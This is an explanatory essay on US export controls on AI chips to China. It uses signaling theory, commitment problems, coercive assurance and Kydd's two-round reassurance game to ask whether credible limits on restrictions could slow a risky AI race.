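# Credible signals that technology restrictions are limited, and their effect on the AI race

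## What do the restrictions cover, and what would make them limited?

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or services to certain buyers without a government licence. The United States has used export controls since 2018, and far more heavily since October 2022, to keep the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them out of China. American policymakers presented the 2022 controls strictly as a national security measure against China's military modernisation, according to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Beijing saw them as containment, meaning an attempt to hold back a rival's overall development or power rather than deny it particular military uses.

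The disagreement matters beyond trade because a government that believes a rival means to keep it behind permanently may rush its AI programme or take less care over safety, and some failures of very capable AI would hurt both countries. The open questions are whether a state can convince its rival that its restrictions have limits, and whether doing so would make AI development slower or safer.

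### Chips, machines and rented computing power

Most of the computation in a modern AI system is multiplying large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that run many simple calculations at once, do this far better than ordinary processors, and the American company Nvidia dominates the market for them. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, cite estimates that the computing demand of large AI models doubles every six to ten months. Algorithms and data matter too, but a government is unlikely to be able to stop an algorithm from crossing its border. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that computing power is easier to control because outsiders can detect it from the heavy electricity use of large training runs, suppliers can withhold it, and regulators can count it.

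Chipmaking machines matter because a country that has them can eventually make its own chips. The most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, come from one Dutch firm, ASML. China's Huawei designs AI chips that come close to some of Nvidia's, but Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity in 2025 was only 5.3% of Nvidia's.

A company can also rent chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, but they could use more than they owned. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which they accessed over the internet (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Until November 2026, American rules did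 little to stop this remote use.

### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers these rules. For chips it starts from a performance threshold, the technical level above which an item needs an export licence. The main measure is "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = 2 × M × b

Here M is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, and b is the number of bits in each number it handles. An imaginary chip that performs 500 trillion such operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 500 × 16 = 16,000. The October 2022 rule covered a chip if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon began selling China versions of its best chips that exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The bureau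 closed this loophole a year later, and the later thresholds also count performance per unit of chip area.

Chips above the threshold can still be exported if the exporter obtains a licence, which depends largely on how officials review the application. They may apply a "presumption of denial", which makes refusal the default, or weigh each sale case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000, and memory bandwidth under a set limit, from presumed denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. The exporter has to show, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that China will receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers do.

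Other rules depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names companies and organisations that the US government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to send them even goods that other buyers could get without one. *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022), a guide from the law firm K&L Gates, explains that the rules can also cover an item made entirely abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of equipment that is itself such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment or software, so this provision can apply to many chips made outside the United States.

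The newest part of the restrictions, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers rented computing power. Since 19 November 2026, an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will supply a large volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the cut-off for a large volume as a combined TPP of 12,000,000. That equals 750 of the imaginary chips above, which would make a small data centre by current standards.

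### Four ways to bound a restriction

A restriction is limited if its bounds let the rival tell what it will not be denied. It can be limited in scope (which items and buyers it covers), purpose (whether it targets military use or the whole economy), duration, or the conditions for removing it. People who call a restriction "narrow" usually mean its scope, but even a very narrow restriction may have no other limits.

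Suppose country A makes the world's best AI chip, with a total processing performance of 16,000, and requires a licence to sell any chip that fast or faster to country B. A's officials can fairly call the rule modest in scope, because it affects one product and B may buy anything slower. But the rule isn't limited by purpose. Sales to a hospital group in B and to a missile laboratory in B face the same requirement, and neither buyer knows how A will decide. The rule also has no end date and doesn't specify anything B could do to have it lifted.

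Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's leading data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years. If A's chips keep that pace, the best one will be about 11 times as fast as the threshold after five years (2^(5/1.43)) and about 127 times as fast after ten. Even if A never changes its rule, a restriction that at first deprived B of one product will by then deprive it of every leading chip of the past decade, unless B can make its own.

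A could have written the rule differently. It could have set the threshold at a fixed fraction of the performance of its own best chip, so that B could work out how far behind the rule would keep it. It could also have exempted named civilian uses. With an expiry date, A would have had to justify the rule again to renew it. A list of conditions for removing the rule would have given B an alternative to waiting or building its own chips.

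The real American rules have some of these features. Their scope has changed a good deal. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the gap between the best chip available in the United States and the best one Nvidia could sell to China was 23.6-fold under the 2025 thresholds, and fell to 3.54-fold when Washington agreed to let one more model, the H200, be exported. The November 2026 rule is also limited by purpose, because it exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users. Such limits are hard to police, though, because the same chips can train either a recommender or a weapons model. Ansari points out that export controls rely on an ability to check how buyers use chips after the sale, but do not themselves provide it. China also has a policy of turning commercial technology to military use, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export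 Controls and China* (2025) notes, and that gives American officials a reason to distrust any line between civilian and military buyers. These problems probably explain why governments rely so heavily on scope, since officials can measure a chip before it ships.

Duration and removal get much less attention. When the two governments set one-year terms in late 2025, the terms applied to the suspension of certain controls, not to the controls themselves. The Entity List does have a removal procedure. Any listed company may petition the Bureau of Industry and Security in writing, and the Bureau's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) records one success, a Chinese electronics trading company whose case included promises of stricter compliance. Under the voting rule in the same document, a committee of government departments adds a name by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote.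 This procedure is for companies, and it sets no conditions that the Chinese government could meet to end the threshold on chips.

### Two readings of the same rule

Country B can read country A's chip rule as a narrow attempt to keep a few dangerous capabilities out of B's weapons, or as a bid for permanent dominance. The rule's text fits both readings, but they would lead B to expect different next moves from A.

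| What happens next | If A wants narrow denial | If A wants permanent dominance |
|---|---|---|
| B's companies find a way round the rule | A closes the gap | A closes the gap |
| B's factories learn to make an equally good chip | A drops the rule, which no longer denies anything | A goes after the factories' machines and materials |
| A hospital in B offers inspections in return for a licence | A agrees | A refuses |
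| B ends the weapons programme that A gave as its reason | A relaxes the rule | A finds another reason |

B learns most from the cases where the predictions differ most. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose B starts at even odds between the two readings, and thinks a narrow denier would close a loophole 90% of the time and a dominance-seeker 95% of the time. Seeing A close one raises B's belief in dominance from 50% to only 51%. But if B thinks a narrow denier would turn down the inspected hospital 10% of the time and a dominance-seeker 60% of the time, a single refusal raises that belief from 50% to 86%. The factory case distinguishes the two readings less clearly than it appears to in the table, because a state that fears only AI-guided weapons still has a reason to stop its rival from making the chips for them.

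The November 2026 rule shows how little a real case can do to settle which reading is right. It closes a loophole, which we would expect under either reading, and its exemption for recommender systems fits narrow denial. But its stated aim is to keep companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips, whether or not those companies have military ties, and Morrison Foerster describe the whole effort since 2022 as directed at AI for "military and civilian purposes". The evidence from the January 2026 rule is just as mixed, because that rule loosened the controls while naming American "technological superiority" as the goal.

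In signaling theory, a state's type is its true aims, which it knows but its rival does not. A limited type and an unlimited type can publish the same chip rule, so B looks for a costly signal, an act that only the limited type would be willing to take. Type also affects whether the dispute is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond. For example, A restricts chips because it fears B's weapons. B, now less secure, builds its own chip industry and restricts minerals that A needs, which A takes as proof that it was right to worry. This can happen without either state wanting dominance. If A does want dominance, B has understood the situation correctly and has no mistaken belief for reassurance to correct.

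The effect of these signals also depends on B's own preferences. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or to pause, and contrasts two views of that choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so learning that the other is peaceful changes nothing. In a trust dilemma, each would rather pause if the other pauses too, so the outcome depends on what each believes about the other. Signals of limited aims can therefore slow a race only to the extent that it resembles a trust dilemma.

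### Racing faster and racing less safely

An AI race is a competition to develop or deploy more capable AI before a rival does. Risky racing is the narrower case in which a competitor tries to get there sooner by accepting a higher chance of a disaster that would harm everyone. The two often go together. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that building human-level AI without regard for safety is quicker and easier than building it safely, and that a race would therefore take time and money away from safety research, encourage secrecy and make cooperation on safety harder.

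That is a plausible argument, but in some of the experiments on racing, the link between speed and risk is built into the rules. In the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) takes from earlier work by Domingos and Han, a company advances 1.0 step per round if it develops safely and 1.5 if it does not, so no company can be both fast and careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who lagged were more inclined to pick the unsafe option. This is useful evidence about what people do when going faster means taking more risk, but it cannot show how often that is the case. A real government can also speed up development with more money, electricity, engineers and new chip factories, and a laboratory can skip a safety test to save money without finishing any sooner. So Chinese spending on chip factories is evidence of an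 effort to go faster or to depend less on foreigners, but taken alone it is not evidence of risk-taking.

The claim that fear of containment makes AI more dangerous therefore assumes that a restriction changes what the rival thinks the restricting state wants, that this belief changes how the rival develops AI, and that the change raises a risk both states share. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. China's leaders may have already held the belief, since the Congressional Research Service dates the national plan for a world-leading chip industry to 2014, four years before the United States began tightening restrictions. The response may also come from the shortage rather than the belief, since a company that cannot buy chips will look for substitutes whatever it thinks of Washington's motives. Isolating the effect of the belief requires cases where the belief and the shortage do not occur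 together. CSIS describes one from 2025, when the United States cut off chip-design software and restored it within weeks, but Beijing's urgency about replacing the software outlasted the shortage.

A restriction also takes computing power away from the rival, which may delay its reaching dangerous capabilities even if it has become frightened or careless. Fear could make the rival take more risk with each chip, but the controls would leave it with far fewer chips, so the total danger could rise or fall.

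## Why might a rival disbelieve a promise of limits?

Governments that restrict technology usually describe their aims as narrow. After the October 2022 chip rule, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said Washington was "not seeking a decoupling from China", and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said the controls were not meant to stifle China's modernisation. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) compares these statements with the reactions of outside analysts, one of whom wrote that the rule would "openly block China's path" to becoming an advanced economic peer.

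Beijing could learn little from the officials' words, because a US government that wanted permanent dominance would have said the same thing. Announcing containment would have pushed China to replace American technology sooner and made allies such as the Netherlands harder to recruit. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if it carries no penalty and does not bind the speaker. When a government with limited aims and one with unlimited aims would both make the same statement, hearing it should not change a rival's beliefs.

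Talk is more informative when it runs against the speaker's interest. An official who admits to wanting a permanent lead gives the rival some evidence that the goal is dominance, although the official may only be trying to impress voters at home. A public promise also carries some risk, because leaders stake their reputation on it and may lose office for breaking it (Pauly 2025, *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*). But only American voters can punish a US president in this way, and few seem likely to turn against one for being tougher on China than promised. The risk of losing voters therefore probably adds more credibility to threats than to promises of restraint.

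### Unknown aims and changeable aims

A rival might distrust the restricting state's promises even if it knew that state's aims perfectly. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, given that war is costly and some settlement would leave both sides better off. Fearon gave two main explanations. In an information problem, a state knows something its rival doesn't, such as its own strength or resolve, and has a reason to misrepresent it. In a commitment problem, a state cannot bind itself to keep an agreement that it may later gain by breaking. Technology restrictions can raise both problems, because the rival does not know the restricting state's aims, and because those aims, or the balance of power, may change after the promise.

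A commitment problem can wreck an agreement even without uncertainty. Suppose two states, a leader and a laggard, divide something worth 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it and give the rest to the winner. The laggard has an even chance of winning today, so fighting is worth 40 a year to it (half of 80), and the leader must leave it at least that much to keep the peace. Both states know that next year the leader will deploy a weapon that cuts the laggard's chance to 10%. Fighting will then be worth only 8 a year to the laggard, so the leader will be able to keep 92. The leader may sincerely intend to keep leaving the laggard 40, but nothing will force it to. Even if the leader handed over the entire 100 this year, a laggard that looked three years ahead would do better to fight now, since it would expect 120 from war (3 × 40) and 116 from peace (100 + 8 + 8).

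The numbers are invented, but the mechanism comes from Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power produce it in preventive wars, in surprise attacks that exploit a first-strike advantage, and in disputes over assets that affect later bargaining, such as strategic territory. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to superintelligence and concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it is significant. A laggard could also respond less drastically, by racing or by building its own chip industry while it still has time. The strength of these incentives depends on how suddenly AI would change the military balance. If the advantage came gradually, or spread quickly to others, the laggard would have less to fear from waiting.

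Accepting a leader's terms can itself shift power toward the leader. Hawaii signed a trade agreement with the United States in 1876, and its sugar industry came to depend on American importers. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) recounts that Washington used this dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor when the agreement came up for renewal. A country that bought American chips and let its own chipmakers decline would be taking a similar risk, even if the government that first sold it the chips had no plan to exploit its dependence. Later governments may also break a sincere promise. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, after the United States and Britain had worked hard to convince Muammar Qaddafi that they would not attack him. Eight years later, American and British air power helped to overthrow him. The assurance may well have been sincere, but the president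 and prime minister who gave it had since left office.

A state with limited aims can ease the information problem by sending a costly signal, and the political scientist Andrew Kydd has modelled how costly that signal must be. The commitment problem is harder to ease with such signals, because evidence about the current president's aims is only weak evidence about the next president's. Better information also does not always calm a rival. Powell notes that Britain made a series of concessions in the 1930s while it was deeply unsure of Hitler's ambitions, then became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what he wanted.

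### How a threat can weaken its own assurance

Promises of restraint also matter in coercion, in which one state threatens another to change its behaviour. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1966 that such a threat works only with a promise to withhold or lift the punishment if the target complies. This promise is called coercive assurance. For example, "One more step and I shoot" gives someone a reason to stop only if stopping will prevent the shot.

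Whatever a state does to make its threats more believable tends to make its assurances less believable. Pauly calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma. In the simplest case, a more powerful state can more easily carry out a threat, but it can also more easily hurt a target that has already given in.

A leader who brings in more countries or domestic factions can make the punishment harsher, but may then be unable to call it off. In 2017 the US Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia, which made the sanctions look more durable and any presidential promise to end them less reliable. The unanimous vote needed to remove a name from the Entity List has the same effect on a smaller scale.

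A state may also use one punishment to press several demands. In the 1980s, South Africa's leaders faced pressure over both their nuclear programme and apartheid, and concluded that giving way on the nuclear programme would bring no relief from sanctions while apartheid continued. Or the target may suspect that the demands are a pretext. Iraq destroyed its weapons programmes after the Gulf War without fully accounting for them, and its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would be enough. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

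Pauly cites counts in which American threats succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on the method. Weak assurances may be part of the reason, but these figures don't prove it. Targets that expect to lose may give in before anyone makes a formal threat, which would leave mostly harder cases to count. A severe enough threat can also work without much assurance. Iran, for example, partly complied in 2003, scaling back its weapons work after the American invasion of Iraq, although no one had tried to assure it.

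An experiment can separate these influences better than history can. In March 2018, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans online (*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, 2021). Respondents played a policy adviser in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. The Chinese leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses. American experts take the threat to mean provocations against US forces in the East China Sea.

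The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. All read that China and Vietnam had agreed in 2020 to divide another disputed group of islands. Some were told that China had kept to that deal ever since, which gave it a reputation for restraint, and the rest that it had gone back to Vietnam and pressed for more.

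Respondents then rated how likely China was to challenge US forces if Washington refused the demand (the threat) and if it accepted the demand (the assurance), each on a five-point scale. They also chose a response on a four-point scale from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. The table shows the average change in points that each fact produced.

| | China is the stronger side | China has a reputation for restraint |
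|---|---|---|
| Belief in China's threat | +0.40 | no detectable effect |
| Belief in China's assurance | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist | −0.18 | −0.29 |

As the theory predicts, power made the threat more believable and the assurance less so. The first effect was about twice as large, so on balance respondents became more willing to give in. A reputation for restraint made the assurance more believable without weakening the threat, and in a simulation based on the results it made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. This reputation seemed to help a strong China about as much as a weak one.

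These effects are modest. Belief in the assurance varied widely among respondents, and China's reputation explained only about 2% of that variation. But the shift came from a single sentence about one past deal, and a long record might have a larger effect. The respondents were also ordinary Americans imagining themselves as the target. Cebul and colleagues reasonably argue that officials, who tend to think further ahead, should respond in the same direction, and a subset of respondents who more closely resembled officials gave similar results. Still, the study did not test how Chinese officials would judge an American promise.

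### When there is no demand to meet

In the experiment, China wanted the islands, and the United States could end the crisis by conceding them. The American chip threshold is meant to keep certain chips out of China and applies whatever Beijing does, so it has no counterpart to the islands.

Giumelli's *New Analytical Categories for Assessing EU Sanctions* distinguishes sanctions meant to change a target's behaviour from those meant to constrain the target or send a signal. The political scientist von Soest makes a similar distinction and, according to the development magazine D+C, gives stopping the supply of important electronic components as an example of constraint. A state that wants to constrain a rival has a reason to impose sanctions without making a demand first, since the rival could use the time to stockpile.

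By Pauly's definition, a punishment with no demand attached isn't coercion, because the target has no way to avoid it. He cites a senior Bush administration official who was asked, around the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, what Iran should learn from the war, and replied, "Take a number." Iran could not tell from this what, if anything, would keep it safe. Denial measures are less menacing but leave the target with a similar difficulty. Sanctions usually stay in force until someone lifts them, while a military threat does nothing until someone carries it out, so a target may be unable to tell a sanction meant for bargaining from one meant to last.

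The experiment's results therefore apply only in part. Power helped China on balance by making its threat more believable, which made people more willing to concede. When there is nothing to concede, a more believable threat does not help the restricting state, but that state's power still gives the rival reason to fear what it will do next. So the net benefit of power in the experiment should not reassure Washington about its chip controls.

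Reputation probably carries over better, since a rival can still watch whether the restricting state stops where it said it would. But Washington's record is open to interpretation. A Chinese official could compare its closing of the Nvidia loophole in 2023 to China going back to Vietnam for more. An American official could reply that the aim never changed and Washington was only fixing faulty drafting.

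If a restriction comes with no demand, the restricting state can't promise to stop once the rival complies, but it could make other promises. It could promise to go no further, for example by restricting certain chips and buyers but not medicine, aircraft parts or the machines that make older chips. This is close to reassurance, the attempt to convince a rival that one means it no harm, except that the restriction is already doing some harm and the state can only promise to limit it. The state could also name something the rival could do to have the restriction eased, which would turn a measure of pure denial into a partly coercive one. Or it could promise not to tighten the restriction unless the rival takes a specified step. Each of these promises gives the rival something to check, but only if the rival can observe whether the state has kept it.

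### Telling military from civilian use

A promise to restrict only military uses is hard to check because the same chip can serve military and civilian purposes. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied how this overlap affects arms control across 24 kinds of weapons technology. They ask how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the wider economy. Inspections must be closer when the uses are hard to distinguish, and they are more dangerous when the technology is deeply integrated, because inspectors who come to check one thing will see many others.

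Battleships were easy to tell from cargo ships, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not need inspectors. Nuclear fuel plants look much the same whether they serve a power station or a bomb, but states accepted intrusive inspections because nuclear technology has few other uses and inspectors would learn little about the rest of a country's forces. Agreement is hardest when a technology's military and civilian versions look alike and it is also used throughout a country's armed forces and economy. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", and found that states had failed to reach arms control agreements on almost every technology in it, including drones, cyber weapons and space systems. They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too.

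Their reasons fit AI chips well. They judge distinguishability by a technology's physical properties, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. A chip that trains a weapons model is physically identical to one that trains a shopping assistant. Both come from the same factory and sit in similar-looking data centres, and either can switch to the other job with only a change of software. To find out what a chip was doing, an inspector might have to look at the code and data, which companies and armies want to keep secret.

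Kot argues that outsiders also find it harder to separate civilian from military uses where private firms are subordinate to the state and civilian and military industries are closely connected. Since the 1990s, American policy had been to approve exports to China for civilian uses and refuse those that would directly and significantly strengthen its military. According to Kot, officials found this distinction harder to maintain as China's civilian and military sectors grew closer, especially under Xi Jinping, and they replaced it with country-wide limits on advanced technology. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but Kot acknowledges that the argument rests on a single case. A growing fear of China could have produced both the broader controls and the official emphasis on the difficulty of separating civilian from military uses.

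When civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, both sides of a restriction have reason for doubt. If country A in the earlier example refuses to sell chips to a hospital in country B, it may honestly fear that the chips will end up in a missile laboratory, or it may be using the laboratory as an excuse to hold back B's medical industry. B may know that the hospital is genuine and still be unable to tell whether A's fear was sincere. An offer of inspections would help with both doubts, but Vaynman and Volpe's findings suggest that such an offer would be hard to make for a large data centre, where an inspector might learn much more than whether the tenant was a hospital.

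### Blocking a rival out of fear

A leader may hold a rival back across the board without wanting it to be poor or weak for its own sake. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, model two countries with equal resources but unequal technology. The leader first decides whether to share its technology, and the laggard whether to accept it. Each country then divides its productive capacity between "guns" (arms) and "butter" (everything people consume). With probability σ there is peace, and each country keeps the butter it made. Otherwise all the butter goes into a common pool, and each country takes a share that matches its share of the guns. Country i's expected payoff is

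U<sub>i</sub> = (1 − σ) × [G<sub>i</sub> / (G<sub>1</sub> + G<sub>2</sub>)] × (X<sub>1</sub> + X<sub>2</sub>) + σ × X<sub>i</sub>

where G is a country's guns and X its butter. The technology is dual-use in the fullest sense, because it makes a country equally better at producing both.

Sharing technology can help or hurt the leader. A more capable laggard can make more butter, which enlarges the pool that the leader might partly capture. It can also make more guns, which reduces the leader's share and forces the leader to arm more heavily. Which effect is larger depends on how far behind the laggard starts. When conflict is certain (σ = 0), a laggard with less than a third of the leader's technology puts everything it has into guns, so small improvements in its technology only make it more dangerous.

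The table applies the model's formulas to a leader with a technology level of 100, assuming that conflict is certain and that sharing would raise the laggard's level to 100.

| Laggard's starting technology | Leader's payoff if it blocks | Leader's payoff if it shares | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 50 | Block |
| 12.5 | 50 | 50 | Indifferent |
| 20 | 42 | 50 | Share |
| 60 | 40 | 50 | Share |

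In the first row, the blocked laggard makes 5 guns. The leader needs only about 18 guns to win 78% of the pool, and can use its other 82 units of capacity for butter. If the leader shared its technology, each country would make 50 guns and 50 units of butter, and they would split the pool evenly. Total consumption would rise from 82 to 100 and the laggard's from 18 to 50, but the leader's would fall from 64 to 50.

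The laggard may then stay behind for good, which Camacho and colleagues call a "low-technology trap". The leader refuses because the laggard is so far behind, and the refusal keeps it behind. The model covers only one period, so it doesn't show that the trap lasts, but a leader that faced the same gap again would have the same reason to refuse.

The trap becomes less likely as the chance of peace, σ, rises. If σ rises from zero to 50%, the leader blocks only laggards that start below about 5, instead of 12.5. The trap becomes more likely if the laggard has trouble absorbing the technology. If a laggard could reach only 60% of the leader's level even with help, the leader would gain less from the extra butter, so it would block the laggard from any starting point below 22.5.

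Camacho and colleagues draw their evidence from patents filed across borders between 1995 and 2018, using them to measure technology transfer and sanctions to measure conflict. Between countries under sanctions, fewer patents flowed from leaders to laggards when the technological gap was wider, and more flowed when the laggard was better able to absorb technology. Both results fit the model. But a company that files a patent abroad is protecting an invention it has already disclosed, which is different from a government allowing the sale of a chip. The study also counts China among the world's ten leading patent inventors, so it offers little evidence about an American leader and a Chinese laggard.

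The model also fits the two countries poorly because of their relative size. If the laggard has more than three times the leader's basic resources, which the model treats as labour, the leader always shares its technology because it expects to capture part of an enormous output. China has about four times the population of the United States, so the model, taken literally, implies that the United States should share. Real governments worry about losing a war and don't expect to win a share of the rival's consumer goods, which suggests that the model understates how often a fearful leader would block.

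The leader's payoff includes no reward for keeping the laggard poor. It blocks the laggard at level 5 only because it fears what the laggard would do with better technology. A leader that valued its superiority for its own sake would do the same. And because the technology raises the laggard's whole economy, even the fearful leader's refusal to share it holds back the laggard's overall development, as containment would. A laggard that watched only whether the leader blocked or shared could not tell the two kinds of leader apart.

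The rival could tell a fearful leader from a dominance-seeking one at level 20, where the fearful leader would share and the other might still refuse. But this test depends on how the model treats production. According to Camacho and colleagues, if extra effort in making butter yields sharply diminishing returns, the leader can lose from any improvement in the laggard's technology, however small the gap. A fearful leader might then block even a near-equal, and the rival couldn't tell from the refusal which kind of leader it faced.

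In the model, both countries know everything about each other, so the laggard has no doubts about the leader's motives, but it still ends up trapped. Even if the leader proved that it acted only from fear, it would have the same reason to refuse. Its decision would change only if conflict became less likely or the gap between the two countries narrowed.

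## How costly must a concession be to show limited aims?

To show that its aims are limited, a government has to give up something that a government seeking dominance would keep. If country A lets country B buy a chip that B no longer wants, B learns nothing about A's aims, because a government seeking dominance would also approve a sale that loses it nothing. But even a government with limited aims would hesitate to sell B its best chip, because it might be arming an enemy.

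Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out when a concession can fall between these extremes. Kydd's main result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, presented the model with simple payoffs and tested it on people in a laboratory.

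### The two-round game

Two states interact over two rounds. In each round, they simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, and after the first round each sees what the other did. Each state is either benign or hostile, and it knows its own type but not the other's. A benign state corresponds to the limited type in the chip dispute, and a hostile state to the unlimited type. The table gives their payoffs in the second round.

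| Outcome | Payoff to a benign state | Payoff to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

"Benign" here means only that a state would rather return cooperation than take advantage of it. A benign state still fears exploitation and loses as much from it as a hostile state does.

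Trust, written t, is the probability that each state initially assigns to the other being benign. The first-round stakes, written α, are the size of the first-round payoffs relative to those in the second round. If α is 0.5, every first-round payoff is half the amount in the table. In the chip dispute, the first round might be a swap in which A relaxes one chip control and B relaxes one control on minerals. The second round would be a much larger bargain over military AI. The concession is cooperating in the first round, and α measures how much the swap matters compared with the larger bargain.

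A hostile state always defects in the second round because no round follows it. If a benign state believes the other will cooperate with probability p, it expects a payoff of 2p − (1 − p) from cooperating and p from defecting, so it cooperates if p is at least one half. When t is below one half, benign states need evidence about each other before they will cooperate on the larger issue. A first-round concession can provide that evidence only if hostile states would not make the same concession.

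### Deriving the range

Suppose t is below one half, and benign states make the first-round concession while hostile states refuse. If neither type could do better by acting like the other, this is a separating equilibrium, and each state's first move reveals its type.

A hostile state might be tempted to fake. Cooperating in the first round would cost it α whatever the other state did, because it would get 1 instead of 2 from a cooperator and −1 instead of 0 from a defector, each multiplied by α. In return, a benign rival would take it for a friend and cooperate in the second round, and the hostile state could then defect and collect 2. The chance that the rival is benign is t, so the deception is worth 2t on average. A hostile state will not fake if

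α ≥ 2t

A benign state faces a smaller expected cost. If the rival turns out to be hostile, cooperating in the first round costs it α, just as it would cost a hostile state. But if the rival is benign, cooperating gains it α, because it prefers mutual cooperation (2) to exploitation (1). Its expected cost is (1 − t)α − tα, or α(1 − 2t). In return it can expect 2t from the second round, where it will cooperate with any rival that has shown itself to be benign. It will make the concession if α(1 − 2t) is no more than 2t, which means

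α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

A concession therefore separates the two types when 2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

When t = 0.2, the second-round prize is worth 0.4 to either type. With stakes of 0.5, a hostile state would lose 0.5 by faking, so it refuses, while a benign state would lose only 0.3 on average by conceding, so it concedes. With stakes of 0.3, the hostile state would lose less by faking than the prize is worth, so it would be tempted to fake. With stakes of 0.8, the benign state's expected loss is 0.48, which is more than the prize is worth, so it does not concede.

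| Trust (t) | Smallest stakes at which a hostile state won't fake | Largest stakes a benign state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

As long as t is above zero, the upper limit is higher than the lower one. In a 2005 book that Yoder and Haynes quote, Kydd concluded from this that benign states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

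If the stakes are above this range, both types defect in both rounds. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which the types act alike and so reveal nothing. If the stakes are below the range, hostile states sometimes fake good intentions by making the concession. They can't always do so, because a concession that every state made wouldn't change trust, and benign rivals would keep defecting. At t = 0.2, if hostile states fake more than a quarter of the time, a rival that sees a concession will still think the other side is more likely to be hostile than benign. In the resulting mixed equilibrium, a concession is some evidence of good intentions, and benign rivals respond to it by cooperating only some of the time.

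If trust starts above one half and the stakes are low, both benign and hostile states cooperate in the first round. Benign states cooperate again in the second round because of their initial trust, and any hostile states exploit them.

Another equilibrium, in which both states defect throughout, exists at every level of trust and every size of stakes. If each state expects the other to defect no matter what, a lone concession loses α and gains nothing. Kydd, like Yoder and Haynes, sets this possibility aside because he thinks it unrealistic that states with enough trust would settle on defection when cooperation pays better. That seems fair for two states already inclined to cooperate, but less so for rivals that habitually dismiss each other's gestures. Two benign states may therefore never try reassurance, even within the range where it can work.

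### Why deep mistrust leaves so little room

Conceding hurts a hostile state more than a benign one only when the rival is benign, because a benign state then gains from cooperating while a hostile state loses. Against a hostile rival, both lose the same amount. At t = 0.1, nine rivals in ten are hostile, so a benign state loses 0.8α on average by conceding, nearly as much as the α a hostile state would lose. The largest stakes at which a benign state will concede are therefore only 25% above the smallest stakes at which a hostile state won't concede to appear benign.

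Mistrust also lowers the whole range. A hostile state that expects its rival to be hostile has little hope of duping it, so even a small concession is not worth faking. Kydd therefore advises very suspicious states to start with something minor. But some concessions cannot be made small. If the first issue matters as much as the second (α = 1), benign states will take the risk only when t is at least 0.25.

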